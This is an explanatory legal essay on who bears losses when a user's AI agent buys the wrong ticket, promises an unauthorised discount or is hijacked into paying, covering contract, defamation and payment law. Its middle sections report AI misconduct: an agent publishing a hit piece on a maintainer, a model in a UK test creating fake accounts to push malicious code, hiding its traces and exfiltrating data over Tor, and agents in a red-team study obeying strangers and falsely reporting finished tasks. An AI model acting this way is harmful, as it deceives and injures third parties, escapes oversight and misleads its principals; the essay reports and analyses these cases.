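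The panel didn't decide who pays for a wrong ticket. Maya entered the airline's website, but that doesn't establish that she agreed to everything her agent did there, just as walking into a shop isn't a promise to buy. An airline may quote the phrase "a tool, not a person" against her, with support from the *Restatement* and UETA. But the panel used the phrase to interpret the word "whoever" in a hacking statute, so a court dealing with a contract would have to decide the point afresh.

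### Should agency law apply anyway?

Some legal scholars want the law to treat AI agents as agents in the legal sense because, unlike a vending machine, the software now has discretion. Maya's agent, for example, chooses how to carry out her request. Agency law has long dealt with people who delegate choices like these and are unhappy with the result. Under agency law, the outcome also depends on what the user authorised and how much of that the outsider could see, which the tool view leaves out.

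Cheong and colleagues accept that heavy delegation makes the comparison natural, but argue that it fails for three reasons. First, agency law assumes that the principal controls the agent, but Maya controls only her request. The firms that train, host and package the model control the rest, and she can't inspect or change their settings. An outsider can also alter the software's reasoning with planted text, whereas they would have to persuade or bribe a human agent. Second, the software can't fulfil the duties that a human agent owes, such as loyalty and care. Third, the threat of liability deters human agents from misconduct because they have money, a reputation and freedom to lose, and software has none of these.

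The second and third objections mainly concern what Maya could demand from her agent. They are weaker objections to applying the rules on authority between her and the airline, because a court could ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from her request, and what a reasonable airline would have believed, without pretending that the program owes anyone loyalty. The first objection is harder to dismiss. If the provider's hidden instructions steered the agent towards the non-refundable fare, it seems odd to attribute the purchase only to what Maya authorised.

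Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, also reject applying agency law directly. They use it instead to identify harms to avoid, then look for engineering that avoids them. An agent often works through an API, an interface that lets a company limit which requests its software accepts. They argue that such controls can restrain software more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person. They also worry that treating programs like human representatives helps people who want to claim that software is, or will be, conscious.

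Their approach suits an airline whose booking API has a "refundable only" field. It helps less when the agent clicks through an ordinary website in Maya's browser, where the airline's software accepts every order a person could place. Prevention also doesn't settle who bears the loss from the errors it misses. One of their examples is a business whose software sells a product at half its value. They mention a real company whose owner honoured the prices his software had wrongly quoted and kept testing it to prevent more errors. He chose to absorb the loss, but a rule of attribution is needed when an owner refuses to.

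*Delegation Rights* starts from the user's rights. If an agent's authority comes from its user, an airline that would sell Maya a ticket has less reason to treat her software as a trespasser. The Ninth Circuit's view of access fits this argument well. But the agent can have no more authority than Maya has. If she agreed to terms that allow only human buyers, the airline can argue that she had no right to send an agent, and she would have to challenge the terms themselves.

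Under either theory, Maya owes the $540 when an airline sells her an ordinary ticket in good faith, except perhaps where the agent used her login without identifying itself and she objected quickly. She has a better chance of avoiding the charge if she makes her limits clear to the airline before the sale. An airline that knows she wants only a refundable fare can't reasonably believe that her agent may buy another kind. If the software is treated as her tool instead, the airline has reason to know of the mistake.

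## Messages and posts sent in the user's name

Failure C involves no payment, but the agent's email includes an unauthorised 10% discount. If the work in Lisbon is worth $20,000, that discount could cost Maya $2,000, more than three times what the agent could spend on the flight.

The controls that limit a payment have no close equivalent for a message. A message has no amount for software to cap, and once somebody has read it, a mail system can't take it back the way a bank can reverse a disputed card payment through a chargeback.

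A message can also cause kinds of harm that a purchase rarely does. A permission check that only tests whether Maya's agent may email the client would pass all of these:

| What the message does | Example | What a quick correction achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Offers the client 10% off | Withdraws the offer if the client has not yet accepted it |
| Defames | Says that a rival consultant falsified a report | Limits the damage, though some readers may still believe the claim |
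| Discloses | Sends the client another customer's budget | Very little, because the client already knows the figure |
| Deceives | Invents a competing booking so that the client keeps Tuesday free | Lets the client change plans, but not recover lost time |

### Whether Maya owes the discount

The agent had no actual authority to offer the discount, because Maya asked it only to send a message about her arrival. The client had no way to know that, since the email came from Maya's usual address, in her name, and a 10% discount is ordinary for a consultant to offer. As with an order placed through her logged-in browser, apparent authority is hard to apply because the client probably didn't know about the agent. But if a court treats the software as Maya's tool, the email is attributed to her.

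Even if the email counts as Maya's, the promise may not bind her. Under general US contract law, the answer depends on what the two had already agreed:

- If they had not settled a price, the email is an offer. The client can accept it and bind Maya, but she can withdraw it before then.
- If they already had a contract at the full fee, the traditional rule is that a promise to take less needs consideration, meaning something given in return. Keeping Tuesday free at her request might count.
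- If the client gave nothing in return but relied on the promise, for example by committing the $2,000 to another supplier, a court may still enforce it to avoid injustice.

A correction sent within the hour could therefore save Maya the whole amount. If she sees the email in her sent folder and says nothing, the client can argue that she accepted it. The size of the discount matters too, because a 90% discount would have given the client reason to suspect a mistake.

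### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a false assurance from a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for information its website gave a customer.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

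Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Some later accounts, including *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026), attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied.

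The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

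The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a modest precedent. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal never had to weigh a well-prepared defence. Legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. In a commentary, the lawyer Sookman (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

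### From an airline's chatbot to Maya's agent

Rivers's rejection of the airline's argument carries over easily. Maya can't tell her client to take up the discount with her software.

The rest of the tribunal's reasoning is harder to apply to Maya. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed an existing policy, so the tribunal could ask whether the information was false. Maya's agent made a promise about a future price, which is mainly a matter for contract law. The airline also owed a duty of care because of its commercial relationship with the customer. Maya has such a relationship with her client, but she might not owe a similar duty to a neighbour who receives a mistaken message about a street party.

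Maya also has less control over her agent than Air Canada had over its chatbot. The airline could correct the chatbot, and said it had noted the problem in order to do so. Maya can read outgoing emails, but she can't inspect or retrain the model. Rivers did not say what precautions would have been enough, so the decision gives Maya little guidance on how closely to supervise an agent. But her client has a stronger case on reliance than Moffatt did, because nothing in the email pointed to a contradictory statement.

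Later developments have mostly concerned businesses. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported in July that courts, regulators and insurers were making companies bear the cost of answers their chatbots had invented. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, start from *Moffatt* in examining the same question in South Africa. None of this settles what a private person owes when a company's model writes from her account.

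### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Maya's client knows whose name is on the email. In February 2026, however, an agent using an invented name attacked a volunteer, and nobody could tell who had deployed it.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a code change for a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request (Willison, 2026). The project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

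The agent's post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations that an AI system had made up and attributed to him. The site admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility, whereas readers did not know who was responsible for the agent's post.

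The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern shows that software was running, but not what instructions it had received.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality, which the agent could edit, contained the line "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line had appeared.

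Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Nobody has verified the operator's story.

The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. The operator, who never gave a name, kept it running for six days after the attack. The operator had given it separate accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

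A defamation claim would face the same obstacle. In the United States, a private person suing over such a post generally has to prove that it made a false statement of fact about them, that the defendant was at least negligent in communicating it to others, and that it caused harm. An accusation of prejudice may be protected as opinion, but an invented fact is not. The software can't be sued, so the obvious defendant is the operator. Telling an agent to respond without asking, and giving it a blog that nobody checks, would be evidence of negligence. The operator could reply that they had no reason to expect a personal attack from an agent told to fix bugs. A court could order GitHub to disclose account records, but those would help only if they led to a real person.

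404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports a similar episode, in which another agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

### Fake accounts in a government test

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting its malicious code. It had researched the maintainers first, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). When somebody publicly challenged the proposed code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a message it sent to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." A human maintainer refused the code.

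The people who received these messages could see the accounts but not the institute behind them. The institute noticed only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within an hour. Because it had records of every run, it could trace 19 unsanctioned actions to ten of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

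In this case an identifiable organisation, the institute, responded. It told GitHub, worked with GitHub to notify the users involved and remove what the agents had left behind, and acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, such as not telling the model to avoid deceiving people. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October the company described the model's behaviour as severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

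*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the institute's replays the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for this. Models from other providers produced similar results. A rule against deceiving real people is weak protection if a model can convince itself that they are simulated.

### What happens when agents have a mailbox

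*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents in a setting closer to everyday correspondence. The agents were built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework; four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email, the chat service Discord and command-line tools. An agent could answer routine emails by itself but was meant to refer suspicious ones to its owner. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

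The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, accepted false identities and spread defamatory claims to other agents. One agent tried to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program and did not reliably check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

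Maya faces two of these problems whenever her agent handles replies. It has to judge whether someone claiming to be her business partner really is, and she may depend on its account of what it wrote. The researchers concluded that their agents could send email and manage files but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand a task back. Maya's agent might not notice that she should answer a question about price herself.

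The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single successful attack was enough to demonstrate one. Agents refused to help forge emails and resisted some attempts at manipulation. Humans started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling features often broke down.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one user that came to involve other people, and it helps explain why outsiders fare badly. Standard chat software usually has a single "user" role for human input, and training rewards answers that satisfy that user. The client who receives Maya's email has no comparable role in the system.

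The review started from 4,086 database records and identified 118 distinct risks, 94 of them supported by the studies' own data. It found five ways in which other people become involved:

- several people use the same assistant;
- an assistant communicates with others for its user;
- separate users' assistants share memory or other infrastructure;
- a user's files contain information about someone else;
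- microphones or cameras pick up people nearby.

Failure C belongs to the second group. Studies in that group found that assistants revealed private information from a user's email or calendar when dealing with other people, and told recipients more than the task required. When several people spoke to one assistant, it often made attribution errors, such as mistaking one speaker for another or combining their views. In a long email thread, Maya's agent could similarly mistake a colleague's suggestion of a discount for her decision.

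Chen and colleagues included only studies that identified a risk, so their review can't show how often messages cause problems. It does show that the problems are not limited to one experiment, although 30 of the 58 studies were preprints.

### Duties to say that an AI is writing

Maya's client is in Lisbon, so European law may apply to the email. Vonk notes that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required that people be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

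The Act places this duty on the provider, which must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. An agent that answers the client's questions for a week probably interacts directly with the client, but it is less clear that an agent does so by sending one email in Maya's name. A separate duty to label AI-written text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it would not cover a private email about a discount.

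California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. Maya had no such intention, and the law covers public-facing websites and applications, so it may not apply to private email.

### Should every message carry a mark?

A visible line such as "Sent by Maya's AI agent" would give the client a reason to confirm the discount before relying on it. It would also make deception harder to excuse, since an agent posing as a human would be breaking a clear rule. Shambaugh wants policy to go further by requiring AI agents to be identified, holding their operators liable, making their ownership traceable, and obliging platforms to enforce all three.

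A mark is not enough on its own. He already knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent when it attacked him, but he did not know from this who was responsible. Dishonest operators can also leave the mark off, and once people expect one, an unmarked message from a fake account may look more trustworthy. A mark can also help an attacker because it reveals that software may read the reply and follow instructions hidden in it.

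Honest users have objections too. Recipients may take a marked message less seriously, even if the user checked every word. It is also hard to decide when the mark should apply. If Maya writes an email and the agent only corrects the spelling, her client would learn almost nothing from the mark. People will also stop reading the marks if every email carries one.

Senders might also use the mark to avoid keeping their word. A company could attach "AI may make mistakes" to every message and leave customers to check each statement, which is close to the burden that Rivers refused to place on Moffatt. A general warning should count for little if the sender wants people to act on the rest of the message.

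A more useful notice would state the agent's limits and name a person to contact: "Sent by Maya's AI agent. It can confirm travel times but cannot agree prices. Please check any change in price with Maya." Conventional software should add the notice, because a hijacked or mistaken model might leave it out. A client who received this notice would struggle to show that they reasonably believed the agent could offer 10% off. But if Maya had honoured several earlier discounts from the same agent, she would have given the client reason to disregard the notice, and the promise might still bind her.

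## Who bears the loss on a disputed payment

In Failure C, Maya and her client can settle the discount between themselves. When her agent has made a payment, her bank is involved too, and the law may require it to return the money. Whether the bank must refund her is separate from what she owes the seller. If her bank refunds the $540 in Failure B and takes it back from the airline, the airline can still claim the fare from her.

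US law limits how much a customer can lose on an unauthorised transfer, which is a payment that the law does not treat as the customer's own. The limit depends on the payment method.

| Payment | Main rules | Most the customer can lose if it was unauthorised | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card or electronic transfer from a personal account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), Regulation E | $50, $500 or no limit, depending on the delay | Two business days after learning of a lost or stolen card or code; 60 days after the bank sends a statement |
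| Credit card | Truth in Lending Act, Regulation Z | $50 | No fixed deadline for the $50 limit; 60 days for billing disputes |
| Wire or business payment order | Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), Article 4A | The full amount, if the bank followed an agreed security procedure | One year |

### How the limits work

Under Regulation E, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50. After that, the limit is:

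L = min(500, min(50, E) + D)

E is the amount taken before the two days ran out. D is the amount taken after that but before the report, and it counts only if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented it.

Suppose the fraudulent seller in Failure A keeps Maya's debit card details and charges $580 on Monday and $700 on Thursday. Maya learns of the theft on Monday but doesn't call her bank until Friday. If both payments are unauthorised, she loses $500, the lesser of $500 and $50 + $700. If the seller had taken only the $580, she would lose $50 even if she called on Friday, because her delay would have caused no further loss.

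Maya must also report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. If she misses that deadline, she has no protection for later payments that a report would have stopped. A $1,000 charge on day 70 would cost her the full $1,000, in addition to her share of the earlier losses.

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection. A bank therefore can't hold Maya liable for more merely because she chose an unreliable agent.

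Credit cards have no $500 liability tier. Under Regulation Z's commentary, the cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, a right that Regulation E doesn't give debit card users. Goodwin notes that the merchant, not the card issuer, bears that loss in practice.

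Article 4A protects customers less. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. A company whose own agent had been hijacked would struggle to prove that.

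Most personal wires also come under Article 4A, because Regulation E excludes the main wire systems. New York's attorney general has challenged part of that exclusion in a suit against Citibank, arguing that federal law covers the customer's online instruction to the bank.

Maya is travelling for work, so she may be paying from a business account. Regulation E covers only accounts that a person opened mainly for personal or household purposes. If her debit card draws on a business account, who bears the loss depends largely on her contract with the bank. With a business credit card, she normally still has the $50 limit but not the statutory right to dispute an undelivered purchase.

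### Does giving an agent access authorise everything it does?

Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the consumer bears the loss until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. According to the commentary, this holds even when a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

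Goodwin's lawyers apply the exception to AI agents. They call the question of whether the user or the bank is liable "largely settled". On their reading, someone who shares their login or card details bears the loss from whatever the recipient does with them, even if the recipient is software. The user avoids the loss only if they had already told the bank that the permission had ended, or if they can show that the bank broke its own security procedures. Switching the agent off in the provider's app wouldn't count as telling the bank.

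John Lande, who writes for banks, is less sure that banks are safe from liability. In the January post *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns that they "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. Lande describes an AI system that ordered 260 chicken nuggets and asks whether a debit card used that way counts as stolen. He leaves the question open but advises banks to settle on a consistent answer before customers start making claims.

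#### Access gained by fraud

Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person making it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes both regulations, said in 2021 guidance that this covers transfers by a criminal who tricked the customer into sharing login details. So a customer who is deceived into handing over access has not furnished it within the meaning of the exception.

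In Failure A, Maya gave her card to the agent but not to the seller. If the agent entered the number on a fake checkout page, she can argue that the seller obtained it by fraud and used it to charge her. The bank can reply that the seller charged exactly what her agent agreed to pay. A customer who is fooled by a fake shop and pays it with her own debit card has usually authorised that payment, and the bank would say the same applies when an agent pays.

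The dispute then depends on whether a hijacked agent is more like a deceived buyer or a stolen card. A false fare on a page deceives the buyer, while hidden instructions to pay take control of the means of payment, which is closer to theft. Maya's case is much stronger if her provider saved the page with the hidden instructions. She would have an easier argument if she had paid by credit card, because Regulation Z's commentary also covers someone who initiates a transaction through fraud without obtaining the card.

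Lande suggests another version, in which the consumer was fraudulently induced to give the agent her details by a promise that it wouldn't make such purchases. That would require the promise to be dishonest, so a provider that honestly believed its agent could book the right flight hasn't defrauded Maya when the agent books the wrong one.

#### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Read literally, the exception for giving access to another "person" doesn't apply to Maya's agent.

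This argument can also undermine Maya's claim, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer requires that "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent is only a tool, Maya may have initiated the payment herself, in which case it was not unauthorised. In Failure A, she can point to the criminal as the other person. In Failure B, the only candidate is the provider. As an organisation, the provider can be a person, but the bank would answer that Maya gave it access when she saved her card with it.

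#### Proof and benefit

EFTA puts the burden on the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. According to Goodwin, the law presumes authorisation once a consumer has furnished her credentials, but the bank still has to prove that she furnished them. The bank's records may show only that someone used the correct password or card number. But if Maya says in her complaint that she connected an agent, she gives the bank much of the evidence it needs.

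Lande expects consumers to struggle to show that they received no benefit. Maya received nothing in Failure A. In Failure B, she holds a valid ticket for a week when she has no reason to be in Lisbon. She can argue that the ticket is worthless to her, unless she later uses it or exchanges it for a voucher.

#### Signing the protection away

EFTA forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Act. In its 2021 guidance, the CFPB said that this rule prevents a bank from relying on a contract term that removes protection from customers who share their account details. A bank's contract therefore can't make a transfer authorised if it is unauthorised under the Act.

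The rule protects only rights that the Act gives. If Goodwin is correct that giving an agent access makes its payments authorised, a contract term to the same effect takes away none of the user's rights under the Act. Financial-services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

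### Maya's loss in Failures A and B

The figures below apply if Maya uses a personal card, reports the single payment the next day and gets no refund from the seller. They leave out voluntary protection from card networks and issuers.

| | Giving access made the payment authorised | The payment was unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Failure A, debit card | $580 | At most $50 |
| Failure A, credit card | $0 if she disputes the undelivered ticket; otherwise $580 | $0 to $50 |
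| Failure B, debit card | $540 | At most $50 |
| Failure B, credit card | Probably $540 | $0 to $50 |

The second column could realistically apply to Failure A but is very unlikely to apply to Failure B. In Failure B, nobody gained access to Maya's account by theft or fraud, and her agent used the card for the kind of purchase she had requested. If the agent is treated as a human assistant, the commentary on people who exceed their authority applies, and if it is treated as a tool, the payment is Maya's own. Lande mentions that Regulation E also lists an "incorrect" transfer as an error, but the bank sent the right amount to the airline that requested it.

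For a credit card payment, the issuer can rely on implied or apparent authority as well as actual authority. Goodwin says this broad standard arguably covers an agent acting beyond its instructions. Maya could try the separate right to dispute a purchase she didn't accept, and she should reject the ticket as soon as she sees it. But that right doesn't apply if a person she designated accepted the purchase for her. The airline would argue that her agent did so, and that the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Even if the issuer credits her account, the airline still has a contract claim for the fare.

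In Failure A, the type of card could matter more than the theory of authorisation. If a court adopts Goodwin's reading, Maya loses $580 on a debit card but can recover the whole amount on a credit card because no ticket arrived. To recover it, she has to send the card issuer a written dispute within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge.

### Banks block outside agents

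In October 2026 several large US banks decided to keep other companies' agents from moving customers' money. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, sets out what each bank said:

- JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts, citing "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It won't admit outside agents until it has built its own tools to protect customers.
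- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account.
- Citi said it doesn't allow outside agents to log in to accounts or carry out transactions on its platforms. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access.

Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that banks had detected agents inside customer accounts, and that some had attempted transactions that broke bank policy. Neither fact shows how many customers lost money, and an agent can break a bank's policy while doing what its user wants.

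Blocking agents from logging in doesn't stop every agent payment. The bank may see an agent that signs in to its website, but a card purchase reaches the bank through the airline's payment processor. In Failures A and B, Maya's bank might receive a card charge with no sign of an agent. To stop such payments, the bank would have to recognise the agent through the card network or bar customers from using its cards with agents, which Goodwin suggests as a way for banks to limit their exposure.

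### New terms at Citi, Wells Fargo and other banks

In November, Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement, cautioning customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives an agent login credentials or lets it into an account, Citi will treat the agent's actions "as authorized by You". The customer is responsible for the agent's "incorrect interpretation or execution of your instructions", its unintended actions, and any actions beyond the authority the customer gave it.

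If Maya's agent logs in to her Citi account and sends the fraudulent seller $580 by bank transfer, she bears the loss under these terms. She would also bear it if the agent misunderstood her and paid the wrong person. The terms don't obviously cover the card payments in Failures A and B, because the section applies to the use of Citi's website and mobile app.

If login details are "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed" after a customer gives them to an agent, Citi also treats anyone who later uses them as authorised. This goes further than Goodwin's reading. If a thief stole Maya's password from her provider and emptied her account, she would have given access to the provider but not to the thief. Regulation E's commentary on fraud supports treating the thief's transfers as unauthorised. If they are, the ban on waivers would prevent Citi from relying on this term.

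The sentence about agents' errors makes an exception for applicable law, but the sentence about leaked credentials doesn't. The section also says that Citi has "no responsibility or other obligation to investigate" whether the actions were valid. For personal accounts, Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, and a contract can't remove that duty either. The bank normally has ten business days, or longer if it credits the customer's account while it investigates.

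Wells Fargo's new terms, which cover about 70 million digital banking customers, took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder than Citi's wording. It says that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and that the bank may block some tools. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

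The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for everything their representatives did, including transactions that the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. But it defined an authorised representative as "a person". The November terms close that gap in the contract by naming software, but the same gap remains in Regulation E because a bank can't change a federal definition.

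송 (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms. Both banks had older rules that could apply to an AI agent. An earlier version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* held customers responsible for payments by anyone they gave their password to, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization", subject to a separate section on unauthorised use. PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use*, which cover a person-to-person payment service, barred customers from sharing their login with a third party to use the service, except in cases such as guardianship or a power of attorney.

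The banks have a reasonable argument for these terms. A bank that receives a correct password can't see what Maya asked her agent to do, and she chose the agent. But she can't inspect the model or read every page the agent visits. Making her bear the loss encourages her to limit the agent's access, though the provider has little reason to make the agent safer unless she can recover the loss from the provider.

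### The banks' interest in cheap deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents from moving money. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing because switching takes effort, and an agent could do it for them. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that assistants could move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. On $10,000, a customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

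The sums are much larger for the banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to the Apollo report, paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The economist is concerned about more than profits, because banks use these deposits to fund loans.

The October restrictions fit both motives. An agent that can see an account but not move money can't pay a criminal if it is hijacked, but it also can't move Maya's savings to a better account when it is working reliably. Critics aren't the only ones to raise the concern about deposits, because US lenders told regulators that agents could move idle deposits.

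A narrower rule would help separate the two motives. A bank could let agents move money only to accounts it has confirmed are in the customer's own name. That would remove much of the risk in Failure A, although criminals sometimes open accounts in other people's names. It would not protect the bank's cheap deposits. If banks built the security tools they say they need and still refused even these transfers, liability would be a less convincing explanation.

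### Regulators' response

Regulators at first seemed sympathetic. Bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents for financial transactions, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. The Fed declined to comment. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

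By contrast, the November terms drew growing scrutiny of banks' liability policies, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described in early December. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave agents access to their accounts.

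A regulator can consistently welcome blocks on AI agents and question terms that let agents in but disclaim responsibility for the consequences. Blocks limit the customer's choice of software, but they prevent losses, whereas such terms only determine who pays for them.

Federal law restricts California's power to inspect Citi's and Wells Fargo's main banks because they hold national charters. The Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009) that a state can still go to court to enforce its own valid laws against national banks. An examination does not establish that the terms are unlawful.

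### Europe and the United Kingdom

If Maya banked in Lisbon or London, the argument would focus more on whether she consented and how carefully she protected her credentials. The EU's rules come from its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). The UK kept similar rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017 after leaving the EU.

| | US personal debit account | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on an unauthorised payment | $50, rising if the customer reports late | €50 | £35 |
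| Last date to claim a refund | No single cut-off; losses can become unlimited from 60 days after the statement | 13 months after the payment | 13 months after the payment |
| Effect of carelessness | Doesn't raise the limit | Gross negligence can remove the limit | Gross negligence can remove the limit |
| Who must prove authorisation | The bank | The bank | The bank |

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. A record that someone used the correct credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent or gross negligence. Customers must report an unauthorised payment promptly after noticing it, even though the final deadline is 13 months.

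Giving an agent a password is riskier for the customer under these rules in one respect. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, so a bank could argue that Maya was grossly negligent and should bear the whole loss in Failure A. Gross negligence is hard to prove, and a court might not find it in someone who followed the instructions of a widely used product. A US bank can't raise the limit on her liability because she was careless, but it can cite her decision to give the agent access.

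European law also licenses outside companies, called payment initiation services, to start transfers from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. The bank must give a licensed service access unless it has objective grounds for refusing, such as suspected fraud. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. JPMorgan has shut out every outside agent, but an EU bank couldn't impose such a ban on agents that work through a licensed company. An unlicensed agent using Maya's password has no right of access.

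Banks must also use strong customer authentication for most online payments, checking at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, the check must be tied to the amount and the payee. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss on an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This could protect Maya when an agent pays overnight without asking her. But if she had used her fingerprint to approve the fraudulent seller's name and the $580, the bank would have good evidence that she consented.

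Maya has little protection under either system for the wrong-week ticket. If she validly consented to let the agent buy a flight, a mistake about the date doesn't make the payment unauthorised. EU and UK law allow refunds of some payments collected by a seller if the payer authorised the payment without knowing the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Maya's limit was $600, so a $540 charge doesn't qualify.

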